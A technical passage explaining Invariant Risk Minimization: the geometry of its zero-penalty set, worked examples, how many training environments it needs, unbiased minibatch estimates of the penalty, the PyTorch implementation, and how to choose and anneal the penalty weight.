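The 2019 paper also shows that the representations a given $v$ allows are the matrices $\Phi$ whose null space (the set of vectors that $\Phi$ maps to zero) is orthogonal to $v$ and contains every gradient $\nabla R^e(v)$. The largest possible number of independent features is therefore $d$ minus the number of linearly independent gradients.

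In the running example with noise variance $s$, the gradient at $v = (1, 0)$ is $(0, -2s)$. The gradients in both environments point along the second axis, so $\Phi$ must discard $X_2$ and can keep $X_1$. At $v = (0, 0)$ the gradient is $(-2s, -4s)$, and the null space of $\Phi$ can be the line through $(1, 2)$. That leaves the feature $2x_1 - x_2$, which is uncorrelated with $Y$ in both environments, so its best coefficient is zero in both. The zero predictor therefore counts as invariant even on a nonzero representation.

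Part of the theorem still holds when the representation is nonlinear. Kamath and colleagues show that, under squared or logistic loss, allowing a linear classifier on several features admits exactly the same predictors as allowing a single multiplier. As above, this is because no multiple of an optimal coefficient vector does better. They also show that this set includes every truly invariant predictor, meaning one whose classifier is optimal among all functions of the features. A zero penalty is therefore necessary for true invariance, but their result does not rule out predictors that have a zero penalty and are not truly invariant.

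### One ellipsoid per environment

Under squared error the condition has a simple shape. Let $\Sigma_e = \mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]$ and $c_e = \mathbb{E}[X^e Y^e]$, and assume that $\Sigma_e$ is invertible. Half the derivative is then $v^\top \Sigma_e v - v^\top c_e$. With $v_e^* = \Sigma_e^{-1} c_e$ for the least-squares weights, completing the square turns the zero-derivative condition into

$$\Big(v - \tfrac12 v_e^*\Big)^\top \Sigma_e \Big(v - \tfrac12 v_e^*\Big) = \tfrac14\, v_e^{*\top} \Sigma_e\, v_e^*.$$

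This is an ellipsoid centred halfway between the origin and the least-squares weights, and it passes through both.

Any line through the origin of weight space meets the ellipsoid at the origin and at the point on the line with the lowest risk in that environment. Apart from the origin, the surface therefore consists of correctly scaled predictors, one for each direction, however well or badly that direction predicts. The derivative is negative inside the surface, where predictions are too small, and positive outside it, where they are too large. Least-squares regressions on any subset of the inputs also lie on the surface, since each satisfies its own normal equations. With $s = 10$, the ellipse passes through $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0, 0.952)$ and $(0.091, 0.909)$. The last three are the regressions on $X_1$, on $X_2$ and on both.

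With a single training environment, the least-squares solution has zero penalty, so IRMv1 reduces to ERM. Each environment defines an ellipsoid, and the zero-penalty predictors are the points where all the ellipsoids intersect. Each ellipsoid normally removes one dimension, so $m$ environments leave a $(d - m)$-dimensional set. With two environments and 1,000 inputs, this set has 998 dimensions, and only the risk term distinguishes between the predictors in it.

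Every ellipsoid passes through the origin, whatever the data. Arjovsky and colleagues note that their intersection can consist of several disconnected pieces, one of which contains $v = 0$, so the penalized loss is not convex and the result of training can depend on the starting point. The penalty in the running example is not convex, since it is zero at $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ but 125 at the midpoint $(0.5, 0)$, where the derivatives are $-5$ and $-10$.

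### Solving the running example

The 2019 paper does not solve its own example for the IRMv1 objective, but the algebra is short. For $v = (a, b)$, half the derivative in the environment with noise variance $s$ is

$$s\,\big(a^2 + 2b^2 + 2ab - a - 2b\big) + b^2.$$

Let $Q$ be the bracketed expression. If $10Q + b^2$ and $20Q + b^2$ are both zero, subtracting one from the other gives $Q = 0$, so $b = 0$. Then $Q = 0$ reduces to $a^2 - a = 0$, so the only predictors with zero penalty are $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. IRM selects $(1,0)$ because its total risk is 30, half that of $(0,0)$.

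IRMv1, however, has a finite penalty weight, and its minimum is elsewhere. The ERM solution $(1/16, 15/16)$ has a total risk of 1.9 and a penalty of 0.69. For $(1,0)$ to have a lower loss, $\lambda$ must exceed $(30 - 1.875)/0.687$, or about 41. But at $\lambda = 41$, where both have a loss of about 30, the predictor $(0.61, 0.58)$ has a loss of about 10.7. Its penalty is small, and it keeps most of the accuracy that $X_2$ offers.

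The table shows how the minimum changes as $\lambda$ increases. Its last column gives the squared error in a new environment where $s = 10$ and $X_2$ is held at 100.

| $\lambda$ | $a$ | $b$ | Total training risk | Penalty | Error with $X_2$ held at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.9 | 0.69 | 8,800 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 3.3 | 0.28 | 5,900 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 10.4 | 0.035 | 2,100 |
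| $10^4$ | 0.98 | 0.12 | 23.8 | 0.00014 | 143 |
| $10^6$ | 0.999 | 0.026 | 28.5 | 0.0000004 | 17 |
| limit | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 10 |

Some weight on $X_2$ remains at every finite $\lambda$. Where the penalty is zero, its gradient is also zero, because the penalty is a sum of squares. The gradient of the risk is not zero there unless the predictor already solves the ERM problem. At $(1,0)$ the total risk falls at a rate of 60 per unit of $b$, so putting a small enough positive weight on $X_2$ lowers the loss at any finite $\lambda$. Since new environments may set $X_2$ to any value, the predictor in every row above the last still has infinite worst-case risk. Arjovsky and colleagues claim only that the solutions approach those of the constrained problem as $\lambda$ goes to infinity, and the example is consistent with this.

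The approach is slow. For a given $b$, the value of $a$ that makes the penalty smallest is the one with $Q = -0.06\,b^2$, and the penalty is then exactly $0.8\,b^4$. Near $(1,0)$ the loss along this path is roughly $30 - 60b + 0.8\lambda b^4$, which is lowest at

$$b \approx \left(\frac{18.75}{\lambda}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Reducing the leftover weight on $X_2$ tenfold therefore takes a penalty weight a thousand times larger.

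The penalty grows as the fourth power of $b$ along the vertical direction at $(1,0)$ because the two ellipses share a vertical tangent there and touch without crossing. A small step along that tangent changes the derivative only to second order in $b$, and the penalty squares the derivative. If the ellipses crossed at an angle, the penalty would grow as the square of the distance in every direction, and the leftover weight would shrink as $1/\lambda$. The ellipses are tangent because the example, for convenience, gives $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ the same variance. Adding a third environment that differs only in $s$ would not remove the tangency.

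Touching curves are also sensitive to sampling error. Suppose it shifts half the derivative by $\varepsilon_1$ in the environment with $s = 10$ and by $\varepsilon_2$ in the one with $s = 20$. Near $(1,0)$ the two conditions then require $b^2 = \varepsilon_2 - 2\varepsilon_1$. The ellipses no longer meet there if the right-hand side is negative, and they meet at two points, one on each side of $b = 0$, if it is positive. With 10,000 examples per environment, the standard errors of the two shifts are 0.1 and 0.2, so a typical leftover weight $|b|$ is about 0.5. With a million examples, it falls to about 0.17. Kamath and colleagues likewise describe IRM as extremely fragile to sampling.

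The starting point also matters. At $\lambda = 10^4$, the global minimum has a loss of 25.2, but a local minimum near $(0.15, -0.07)$ has a loss of 59.8. Gradient descent that starts close to this local minimum will stay there, and its predictor will be hardly better than one that always outputs zero.

The values of $\lambda$ depend on the example's units. Measuring every variable in units ten times as large divides the risk by 100 and the penalty by 10,000, so the threshold rises from 41 to 4,100. Under squared error, a penalty weight that suits one regression problem is therefore a poor guide to the weight another needs.

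### From training environments to new ones

Theorem 4 covers only the training environments. To show that a predictor with zero penalty also predicts well in other environments, Arjovsky and colleagues need the training environments to differ enough that only stable relations hold in all of them. Two random halves of one dataset would not be enough, because both have the same distribution, so every predictor that is correctly scaled in one is correctly scaled in the other.

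Their Theorem 9 makes this precise for linear data. The label is a linear function of hidden variables $Z_1$ plus noise $\epsilon$ that has mean zero and is independent of them:

$$Y^e = \gamma^\top Z_1^e + \epsilon^e.$$

The $d$ inputs are linear mixtures of $Z_1$ and of other hidden variables $Z_2$, which may be correlated with the noise in any way, and some linear map recovers $Z_1$ from the inputs. A representation of rank $r$ (one with $r$ independent features) that passes the invariance test in the training environments then passes it in all environments, provided that the training environments number at least

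$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

and lie in "linear general position". This last condition is a requirement of diversity. For each environment and each non-zero vector $x$, form the vector $\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]x - \mathbb{E}[X^e \epsilon^e]$. For every choice of $x$, the vectors from the different environments must span more than $d - r$ dimensions. (The paper is inconsistent about the count. The definition of general position asks for strictly more than $d - r + d/r$ environments, and the theorem for at least that many.)

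Suppose, for contradiction, that the difference $x$ between the weights that training found and the correct ones is not zero. Passing the invariance test means that the vectors just described all lie in the null space of $\Phi$, which has only $d - r$ dimensions. But general position requires these vectors to span more than $d - r$ dimensions.

With ten inputs, the formula requires 19 environments at rank 1 and seven at rank 5. Arjovsky and colleagues find it encouraging that higher-rank representations need fewer environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) object that the rank is unrelated to the objective, so training does not favor high-rank representations. They also point out that for images, where $d$ is the number of pixels and useful representations have a much lower rank, the required number of environments is on the order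 of $d$.

In the running example, $d = 2$ and $r = 1$, so the formula gives three environments, but two are enough to single out $(1,0)$ as the only non-zero solution. The theorem would not cover this example with any number of environments that differ only in $s$. For the zero predictor, the vectors in the diversity condition are $(-s, -2s)$, which are parallel for every $s$, so general position fails. General position would have ruled out the spurious solution, which is the feature $2x_1 - x_2$ with coefficient zero, but here the risk term rules it out instead. Environments that differ in a single number can easily violate general position, even though the paper shows that it fails only on a set of measure zero.

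A successful transfer lets the predictor extrapolate beyond the training environments. One alternative is to minimize the worst risk among the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this amounts to ERM with the environments reweighted. In the running example, any reweighting gives $X_2$ a coefficient between 0.909 and 0.952, so no choice of weights comes near the invariant rule.

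#### How many environments are necessary

Theorem 9 gives a sufficient number of environments, and Rosenfeld and colleagues give a matching lower limit for a classification problem. In their model the label is $+1$ or $-1$, and each hidden feature is Gaussian with a mean proportional to the label. The means of the invariant features are the same in every environment, while those of the $d_e$ environmental features vary. The inputs are a linear mixture of all these features. If there are more than $d_e$ training environments, then under mild conditions any linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier uses only the invariant features. If there are $d_e$ or fewer and the environmental means are linearly independent, some representation that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so it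 does better on the IRM objective.

An example with two environmental features shows why. Let their means be $(2, 1)$ times the label in one training environment and $(1, 2)$ times the label in the other, with independent noise of variance 1. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum has a mean of 3 times the label and a variance of 2 in both, so it looks invariant. The sum identifies the label 98% of the time, while an invariant feature with mean equal to the label and variance 1 does so 84% of the time. The best classifier using both the sum and the invariant feature is right 99% of the time in training, but its accuracy falls to 7% in a new environment with means of $(-2, -1)$ times the label. A third training environment with means of $(2, 2)$ times the label would show that the sum is not invariant, and no other nonzero weighting of the two features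 has the same mean in all three.

This failure comes from IRM itself, not from the IRMv1 approximation. The probability of each label given the sum is the same in both training environments, so the sum also satisfies IRM's exact constraint.

With five invariant features, 100 environmental ones and no redundant inputs, the bound of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires 101 environments, while Theorem 9 at rank 5 requires 121. Khezeli and colleagues prove that more than $d_e$ environments are enough for squared error, under a slightly different diversity condition and with the usual exception of a zero classifier. With one environmental feature, the Rosenfeld and Khezeli results both require two environments. The running example also needs two, although its data do not follow this model.

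Datasets with 101 labelled sources are rare, so the practical case for IRMv1 depends on problems where a few environments suffice for some other reason. Arjovsky's thesis describes a family of such problems. The label is binary, with a hidden discrete cause and a hidden binary effect. The input is an unknown but invertible function of the cause and effect, as when an image shows both a digit and a colour. The effect agrees with the label at a different rate in each environment. For almost every pair of rates, two environments are enough to ensure that any representation invariant across them discards the effect, however flexible the network. But the proof requires the expected label to match across environments at every value of the representation. As Arjovsky acknowledges, this condition is stronger than linear invariance, and therefore stronger than a zero IRMv1 penalty.

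### Where a zero or tiny penalty misleads

The zero representation is the simplest example. Its penalty is zero even when the average label is far from zero and predicting a nonzero constant would do better. Minimizing the full objective will usually still avoid this representation, because the risk term is high.

The risk term fails to reject a spurious predictor in the two-feature problem of Kamath and colleagues, which belongs to Arjovsky's two-environment family. Both inputs are $+1$ or $-1$. $X_1$ agrees with the label 90% of the time everywhere, while $X_2$ agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The ellipses make it possible to find the solution by hand. Let $B$ be the correlation between $X_2$ and the label, which is 0.6 or 0.5. For the predictor $a x_1 + b x_2$, half the derivative under squared error is

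$$a^2 + b^2 - 0.8a + B\,(1.6ab - b).$$

The penalty is zero for both values of $B$ only if $b = 0$ or $a = 0.625$. The case $b = 0$ gives the zero predictor and the invariant predictor, $(0.8, 0)$. The case $a = 0.625$ gives two more points where the ellipses cross, at $b = \pm 0.331$. Because $B$ drops out of the equation in this case, both points lie on the ellipse of every environment of this kind, and adding more such environments would not remove them.

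The crossing with $b = 0.331$ has the lowest training risk of the four. When both inputs are $+1$, it predicts 0.96, which is above the label's true averages of 0.95 and 0.93 in the two training environments. When only $X_1$ is $+1$, it predicts 0.29, which is below the true averages of 0.38 and 0.50. These errors cancel in the scaling derivative. Kamath and colleagues report a loss of 0.38 for this predictor in a test environment where $X_2$ agrees with the label only 10% of the time, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for exact IRM.

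The same relaxation does find the invariant predictor in the two-bit version of the original coloured-digits problem, where the stable input agrees with the label only 75% of the time. Repeating the calculation with a general correlation $\rho$ between $X_1$ and the label gives extra crossings at $a = 1/(2\rho)$ and $b^2 = \tfrac12 - 1/(4\rho^2)$. These exist only if $\rho$ exceeds 0.707, which corresponds to an agreement of about 85%, so they are absent at 75%. Under squared error, the success of the scalar penalty in the original setting therefore depends on how noisy the labels are.

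Nonlinear representations allow a different way to keep the penalty small without being invariant. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Its penalty shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features. In environments far enough from the training ones, it matches ERM on nearly all inputs, and it is almost always wrong if the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough. Their theorem proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that gradient descent finds it, and Kamath and colleagues note that the result relies on training environments that barely overlap.

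Khezeli and colleagues trace this counterexample to the scale of the features. Under squared error, the gradient penalty on a vector of features lies, up to a constant factor, between the classifier's excess risk times the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]$ and its excess risk times the largest. In the construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the environmental features are almost always set to zero, so the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero and a classifier can be far from optimal on those features with almost no increase in the penalty.

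## Estimating the penalty from minibatches without bias

Theorem 4 and the worked examples treat each environment's risk as a known function. In training, both terms of the IRMv1 loss must be estimated at each step from a batch of examples, often a few dozen. The average loss over a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the risk. The penalty is harder to estimate because it is the square of an average gradient. Squaring the batch's average gradient gives an estimate that is too large on average, because the squares of the random errors are positive and don't cancel.

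### Squaring a batch gradient overstates the penalty

For example $k$ in an environment, let

$$g_k = \frac{d}{dw}\,\ell\big(w\,\Phi(X_k), Y_k\big)\Big|_{w=1}.$$

Over the whole environment, $g_k$ has a mean $\mu$, which is the derivative of the risk, and a variance $\sigma^2$. The quantity to estimate is $\mu^2$. The obvious method is to average $g_k$ over a batch of $n$ independent examples and square the result. The average $\bar g$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/n$, and the mean of a square is the squared mean plus the variance, so

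$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g^2] = \mu^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Suppose $\mu = 0.05$, $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 64$. The true square is 0.0025, but the estimate averages 0.018, about seven times the true value. Reducing the excess to a tenth of the true value would take 4,000 examples per batch.

The excess affects training because $\sigma^2$ depends on the model, whereas adding a constant to the loss wouldn't change its gradient. Squaring batch gradients therefore adds a second penalty, $\lambda\sigma^2/n$ per environment, on how much $g_k$ varies between examples. This penalty favours predictors with small outputs or small errors, whether or not they are invariant.

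In the two-input regression example, the noise variance $s$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. For the invariant predictor $x_1$, the derivative on one example is $-2$ times $x_1$ times the noise in $Y$, and its variance is $4s^2$, or 400 and 1,600 in the two environments. In batches of 64, the squared gradients add up to 31 on average, although the true penalty is zero. The ERM predictor makes much smaller errors, so variance adds only 3.4 to its true penalty of 0.69, for a total of 4.1. The squared batch gradient therefore makes the ERM predictor look more invariant than $x_1$. ERM also has the lower risk, so no penalty weight can make $x_1$ the better choice. The ranking is correct only when each environment's batch has more than about 2,600 examples. The predictor that always outputs zero has no gradient variance, and for any $\lambda$ above 0.96 it also beats $x_1$ in batches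 of 64.

### Multiplying two independent estimates

If $A$ and $B$ are independent and both have mean $\mu$, then $\mathbb{E}[AB] = \mu^2$. The errors in $A$ and $B$ are independent, so their product averages to zero. Arjovsky and colleagues use this fact in two ways, one in the text of their 2019 paper and the other in the code in its Appendix D.

The formula in the text takes two random batches $i$ and $j$ of size $b$ from the same environment, pairs up their examples, and sums the products:

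$$\sum_{k=1}^{b} g_k^{\,i}\, g_k^{\,j}.$$

Each product has mean $\mu^2$, so the sum has mean $b\mu^2$. The paper calls the sum an unbiased estimate of the squared gradient, which is true only up to a factor of $b$. Implementing the formula as printed, with a risk term averaged over the batch, makes the effective penalty weight proportional to the batch size, so going from 32 pairs to 256 would make the penalty eight times stronger. Dividing the sum by $b$ removes this dependence.

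The code averages first and multiplies afterwards:

$$\Big(\frac1b\sum_{k=1}^{b} g_k^{\,i}\Big)\Big(\frac1b\sum_{k=1}^{b} g_k^{\,j}\Big).$$

This is also unbiased, with no stray factor, and it is far less noisy. With $n = 2b$ examples in total, the variances are

$$\text{averaged pairs: } \frac{4\mu^2\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^4}{n}, \qquad \text{product of half-batch means: } \frac{4\mu^2\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{4\sigma^4}{n^2}.$$

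The table gives the results for the batch of 64. The standard deviation in its first row assumes that $\bar g$ is roughly normal.

| Estimate from 64 examples | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the batch mean | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| Sum of 32 paired products | 0.08 | 5.7 |
| Average of 32 paired products | 0.0025 | 0.18 |
| Product of two half-batch means | 0.0025 | 0.034 |
| Average over all pairs of different examples | 0.0025 | 0.026 |

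The product of the two half-batch means is the average of all $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ products between the halves, while the paired version averages only 32 of them. To bring the standard deviation down to 0.0025, the true value of the penalty, the half-batch product needs about 1,900 examples and the paired average needs about 320,000.

The estimator in the last row averages the products of all pairs, including pairs within the same half. It equals $\big[(\sum g_k)^2 - \sum g_k^2\big]/\big(n(n-1)\big)$. It needs a separate derivative for each example, but this takes little compute in IRMv1 because under logistic loss the derivative is the logit times the prediction error, $f(p - Y)$.

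On a single batch, the biased estimate is slightly more accurate than the half-batch product, with a root mean squared error of 0.030 against 0.034. Over many steps, the product is better. The average of 1,000 half-batch products has a standard deviation of about 0.001, while the average of 1,000 squared batch gradients settles at 0.018. The gradients of these estimates with respect to the model's parameters behave the same way, so only the half-batch product pushes the model in the right direction on average.

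### When the estimate is negative

The true penalty can't be negative, but the product of two half-batch means is negative whenever the means have opposite signs. In the example, this happens in about 48% of batches. Scaling the outputs down would then lower the loss on one half of the batch and raise it on the other. This is common when the true derivative is small relative to the noise, and it isn't evidence that the model is good.

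Gradient descent still works when the penalty estimate is negative. Write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the two half-batch derivatives. The gradient of their product is $g_2\nabla g_1 + g_1 \nabla g_2$. If $\nabla g_1$ and $\nabla g_2$ are nearly equal, this is roughly $(g_1 + g_2)\nabla g_1$, so the sign of $g_1 + g_2$ determines whether a step raises or lowers both derivatives. With $g_1 = 0.2$ and $g_2 = -0.1$, the estimate is $-0.02$, but the step still lowers both derivatives, which moves their positive average toward zero.

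Negative estimates can push the total loss in a training log below zero, but replacing them with zero brings back much of the bias. In the example, the clipped estimate averages 0.012, nearly five times the true square.

More seriously, the estimate is unbiased only for a predictor that was not trained on the same examples. Under logistic loss, the derivative on one example is never lower than $-0.28$, which it reaches at a margin of 1.28, but it grows without limit as a wrong answer becomes more confident. Suppose that a network gives one of the $N$ training examples in an environment a margin of $-G$ and all the others a margin of 1.28. The product of the bad example's derivative and any other example's is then about $-0.28G$. Averaged over random splits, the estimate falls by about $0.56G/N$, while the risk rises by about $G/N$. When $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.8, the network can therefore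 lower the total loss without limit by making this one mistake more confidently. The squared batch gradient prevents this because it is never negative. A linear model trained on thousands of examples can't single out one of them like this, but a large network that memorizes its training set could.

### The Appendix D code

Appendix D contains a complete regression experiment written in PyTorch, a library that records each calculation as a graph and differentiates it automatically. The program's function `compute_penalty` calculates the half-batch product.

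The function takes one loss per example and the dummy classifier. `losses[0::2]` selects the losses at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, and `losses[1::2]` selects the rest. The function averages each half and calls `grad` to differentiate the average with respect to `dummy_w`, which gives the gradients `g1` and `g2`. It then returns `(g1 * g2).sum()`. The sum has only one term when $w$ is a single number, but the same line gives the inner product of the gradients if $w$ is a vector with one multiplier per class.

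The data come from `example_1`, a larger version of the two-input problem. It draws two causes, two intermediate variables that each equal a cause plus noise, and two effects that each equal an intermediate variable plus noise. The four inputs are the causes and the effects, and the label is the sum of the intermediate variables. There are two environments with 10,000 examples each, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in one and 1.0 in the other.

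The model `phi` is a vector of four weights, all starting at 1. The invariant solution has weight 1 on the two causes and 0 on the two effects, so training has to reduce the effects' weights to 0. The optimizer updates only `phi`, so `dummy_w` stays at 1.0. The squared-error loss uses `reduction="none"`, which keeps the losses separate so that `compute_penalty` can split them.

At each of 50,000 steps, the program does the following for each environment in turn: it shuffles the examples with `torch.randperm`, multiplies the model's output by `dummy_w`, computes the losses, and adds the environment's penalty and average loss to two running totals. The shuffle puts different examples in the two halves at every step, so over many steps the estimate approaches the average over all pairs. It also prevents errors from ordered data. If a file alternated between cows and camels, slicing it without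 a shuffle would put all the cows in one half and all the camels in the other, and the product would no longer estimate a square.

The program then clears the old gradients, multiplies the total risk by $10^{-5}$, adds the total penalty, differentiates the sum with respect to `phi`, and takes a gradient descent step.

#### Keeping the graph

Both calls to `grad` include `create_graph=True`. By default, PyTorch returns a derivative as a plain number with no record of how it depends on the model. That is enough for ordinary training, which differentiates the loss once. The IRMv1 penalty is computed from derivatives, which training must differentiate again with respect to `phi`. Setting `create_graph=True` makes PyTorch record the first differentiation so that it can perform the second.

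If a programmer leaves out `create_graph=True`, the first call to `grad` discards the graph that both halves of the minibatch share, and the second call stops with an error. The option named in PyTorch's error message, `retain_graph=True`, keeps the old graph but does not record the new derivatives. The program then runs and includes the penalty in the loss, but the penalty has no effect on the weights.

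A bug report in Lightrun's *IGA implementation* seems to describe this mistake in DomainBed, a library for comparing methods that train on several data sources. It concerns a different penalty, IGA, which squares the gap between each environment's gradient and the average gradient. The quoted code computes both gradients with only `retain_graph=True`, and the user attributes the error to `create_graph`.

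For IRMv1, keeping the graph takes little extra memory or computation. The dummy classifier multiplies the model's output, so the first differentiation goes back from the loss only as far as that multiplication, without going through the network. PyTorch stores only a few extra numbers per example and output. The final backward pass then differentiates the risk and the penalty together. IGA differentiates with respect to every parameter of the network, so its first differentiation runs through all the layers, and PyTorch has to store that whole calculation to differentiate it again.

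Organizing the data takes more work. *Feasibility of Implementing Invariant Risk Minimization*, a discussion on the fast.ai library's forum, lists two difficulties in moving the code to fast.ai: the code keeps separate totals for each environment, and its loss contains gradients and needs a random split. A standard training loop draws one batch from pooled data and passes the predictions to a loss function, with no record of which environment each example came from.

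### Batch size in published code and experiments

*Trainer IRM*, a page in Marr Lab's documentation for the DomainLab library, follows Appendix D by dividing each minibatch into two subsets and multiplying their gradients. Other code may square a single gradient. A user can tell the two methods apart from a training log, because a squared gradient is never negative, whereas the product of the two subsets' gradients should often be negative once the penalty is small.

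The choice of estimator matters little for the original experiment on coloured digits. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) report in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* that the 2019 experiment used all 50,000 training images at every step, and that most later methods used the same set-up. With 25,000 images per environment and $\sigma = 1$, squaring the gradient adds only 0.00004 to the estimate.

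Zhang and colleagues argue that such large batches make the results worse. They trained IRMv1 and six related methods on coloured digits with the full batch and with small batches, and measured accuracy averaged over several test environments. Small batches raised the accuracy of IRMv1 from 67.13% to 68.33%, and the average over all seven methods from 67.02% to 68.44%. Small batches also worked better than three techniques designed to improve large-batch training, the best of which reached 67.79% with IRMv1. A variant that trains the classifier together with the representation, instead of fixing it, gained the most, rising from 65.39% to 68.37%. In a comparison of three methods, the differences nearly vanished at a batch size of 1,000, so some published rankings of these methods may reflect batch size more than the penalties.

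This result seems to conflict with the calculation above, in which a larger batch is always better. Zhang and colleagues argue that noisy steps help training escape sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply, and reach flatter ones that generalize better. That is plausible, since the same effect is known from ERM. But if the code squares a batch gradient, reducing the batch from 50,000 images to 1,000 also makes the excess term $\sigma^2/n$ fifty times larger, so the two runs minimize different objectives. Training with both estimators at a batch size of 1,000 would distinguish the two explanations. The gain for IRMv1 is only 1.2 points under either explanation.

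### How many examples the constraint needs

The size of the whole training set also limits how accurately the penalty can be estimated, however the batches are chosen. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies a version of the problem that minimizes the risk while keeping the penalty, averaged over environments, at or below $\epsilon$. The paper estimates the penalty with the average of paired products. This is the noisier of the two unbiased estimates, but its terms are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far such an average is likely to stray from its mean, applies directly.

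Their main result for data with spurious features uses the linear model of Theorem 9. Let $L'$ be the largest possible size of the derivative on one example, $|\mathcal{H}|$ the number of candidate predictors, and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. If the training set has more than

$$\frac{16\,L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every solution lies within a distance $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the weights of the correct invariant predictor. The environments must be diverse enough, and the candidates must include the correct predictor and exclude those close to zero. The published proof corrects an error that Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found in an earlier version.

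With $L' = 1$, a million candidates, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the formula requires 2.8 million examples to get within 0.1 of the correct weights. Halving that distance takes sixteen times as many. The standard bound for ERM, $(8L^2/\nu^2)\log(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)$, requires 1.4 million examples to get within $\nu = 0.01$ of the lowest possible risk when losses are at most $L = 1$. But ERM converges to a predictor that uses the spurious features, however many examples are used.

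The bounds give sufficient sample sizes, and the one for the penalty is probably larger than necessary. Its $1/\epsilon^2$ scaling matches the noise of paired products, whose standard deviation falls below $\epsilon$ only when $n$ exceeds about $2\sigma^4/\epsilon^2$. When the true penalty is near $\epsilon$, the half-batch product reaches the same standard deviation with $n$ of about $4.8\,\sigma^2/\epsilon$. This suggests that a better estimator would need much less data, but it doesn't prove it, because a bound has to hold for all candidates at once.

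Under covariate shift, where the relation between the full input and the label is the same in every environment, ERM and the constrained method converge to the same predictor. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for a large set of candidates, the two methods also need about the same number of examples.

They tested both predictions on coloured digits, with ten runs at each size. In the original version, the colour depends on the label, and this dependence reverses in the test environment. In the covariate-shift version, colour and digit are correlated only because of how the experimenters select the images. The table gives the percentage of errors in the test environment.

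| Training examples | Original, ERM | Original, IRMv1 | Covariate shift, ERM | Covariate shift, IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 42.8 |
| 5,000 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| 10,000 | 74.7 | 60.4 | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| 30,000 | 69.9 | 49.6 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| 60,000 | 72.0 | 32.8 | 8.2 | 9.6 |

On the original task, IRMv1 is no better than ERM at 5,000 examples and still no better than guessing at 30,000. At 60,000, its error approaches the 25% that label noise makes unavoidable. In a third version, where a hidden common cause links colour and label, IRMv1 still has a 45% error rate at 60,000 examples, compared with 68% for ERM.

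More examples don't always bring IRMv1 closer to the correct weights. In a regression task with ten inputs, some of them effects of the label, the squared distance between the IRMv1 weights and the correct ones falls from 0.82 at 50 examples to 0.53 at 1,000, and is 0.54 at 2,000. ERM's distance ends at 0.77. The task has only two training environments, far fewer than Theorem 9 requires at rank 1, so the sample-size guarantee doesn't apply. Ahuja and colleagues also used held-out data from the training environments to choose $\lambda$ from values no larger than 0.1, and such a small weight could by itself keep the solution away from the invariant one.

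## Choosing the penalty weight and when to apply it

In the two-input regression example, the leftover weight on the spurious feature shrinks only as $\lambda^{-1/3}$, so IRMv1 needs a large penalty weight $\lambda$. But a large $\lambda$ at the start of training can leave a model with outputs close to zero. Most implementations therefore use annealing, which means they train with little or no penalty at first and then raise $\lambda$.

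### The trap near zero output

A model with one parameter is enough to show the problem. Let $b$ be the parameter and $(b-1)^2/2$ the risk, so that the best value is $b = 1$. Multiplying the output by $w$ turns the risk into $(wb-1)^2/2$, whose derivative at $w = 1$ is $b^2 - b$. The IRMv1 loss and its slope are then

$$L(b) = \tfrac12 (b-1)^2 + \lambda\,(b^2-b)^2, \qquad L'(b) = (b-1)\,\big(4\lambda b^2 - 2\lambda b + 1\big).$$

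The solution $b = 1$ has zero risk and zero penalty, so ERM and IRMv1 have the same global minimum. For $\lambda$ below 4, the last bracket is always positive and gradient descent reaches $b = 1$ from any starting point, given small enough steps. For $\lambda$ above 4, the bracket is zero at two more points,

$$b = \tfrac14\Big(1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4/\lambda}\Big).$$

The smaller one is a second minimum, close to $1/(2\lambda)$ when $\lambda$ is large. The larger one is the top of a barrier between the two minima.

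| $\lambda$ | Second minimum | Top of the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 5 | 0.138 | 0.362 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.444 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 100,000 | 0.000005 | 0.500 |

At $\lambda = 100$, gradient descent ends at $b = 0.005$, where the loss is 0.50, if it starts below $b = 0.495$, and at $b = 1$, where the loss is zero, if it starts above. The loss rises to 6.4 between these two endpoints because the penalty is zero at $b = 0$ and $b = 1$ but large in between. A newly initialized network usually has outputs close to zero, so it starts on the side that leads to $b = 0.005$.

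A short period of ERM fixes this. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no penalty, gradient descent from $b = 0.1$ reaches 0.469 after five steps and 0.522 after six. If $\lambda$ jumps to 100 after the fifth step, $b$ falls back to 0.005. Waiting until after the sixth step lets $b$ continue to 1, if the learning rate is then small enough for the steeper loss. Raising the weight gradually also works, as long as $b$ stays above the top of the barrier, which is at 0.25 when the barrier first appears and never moves above 0.5.

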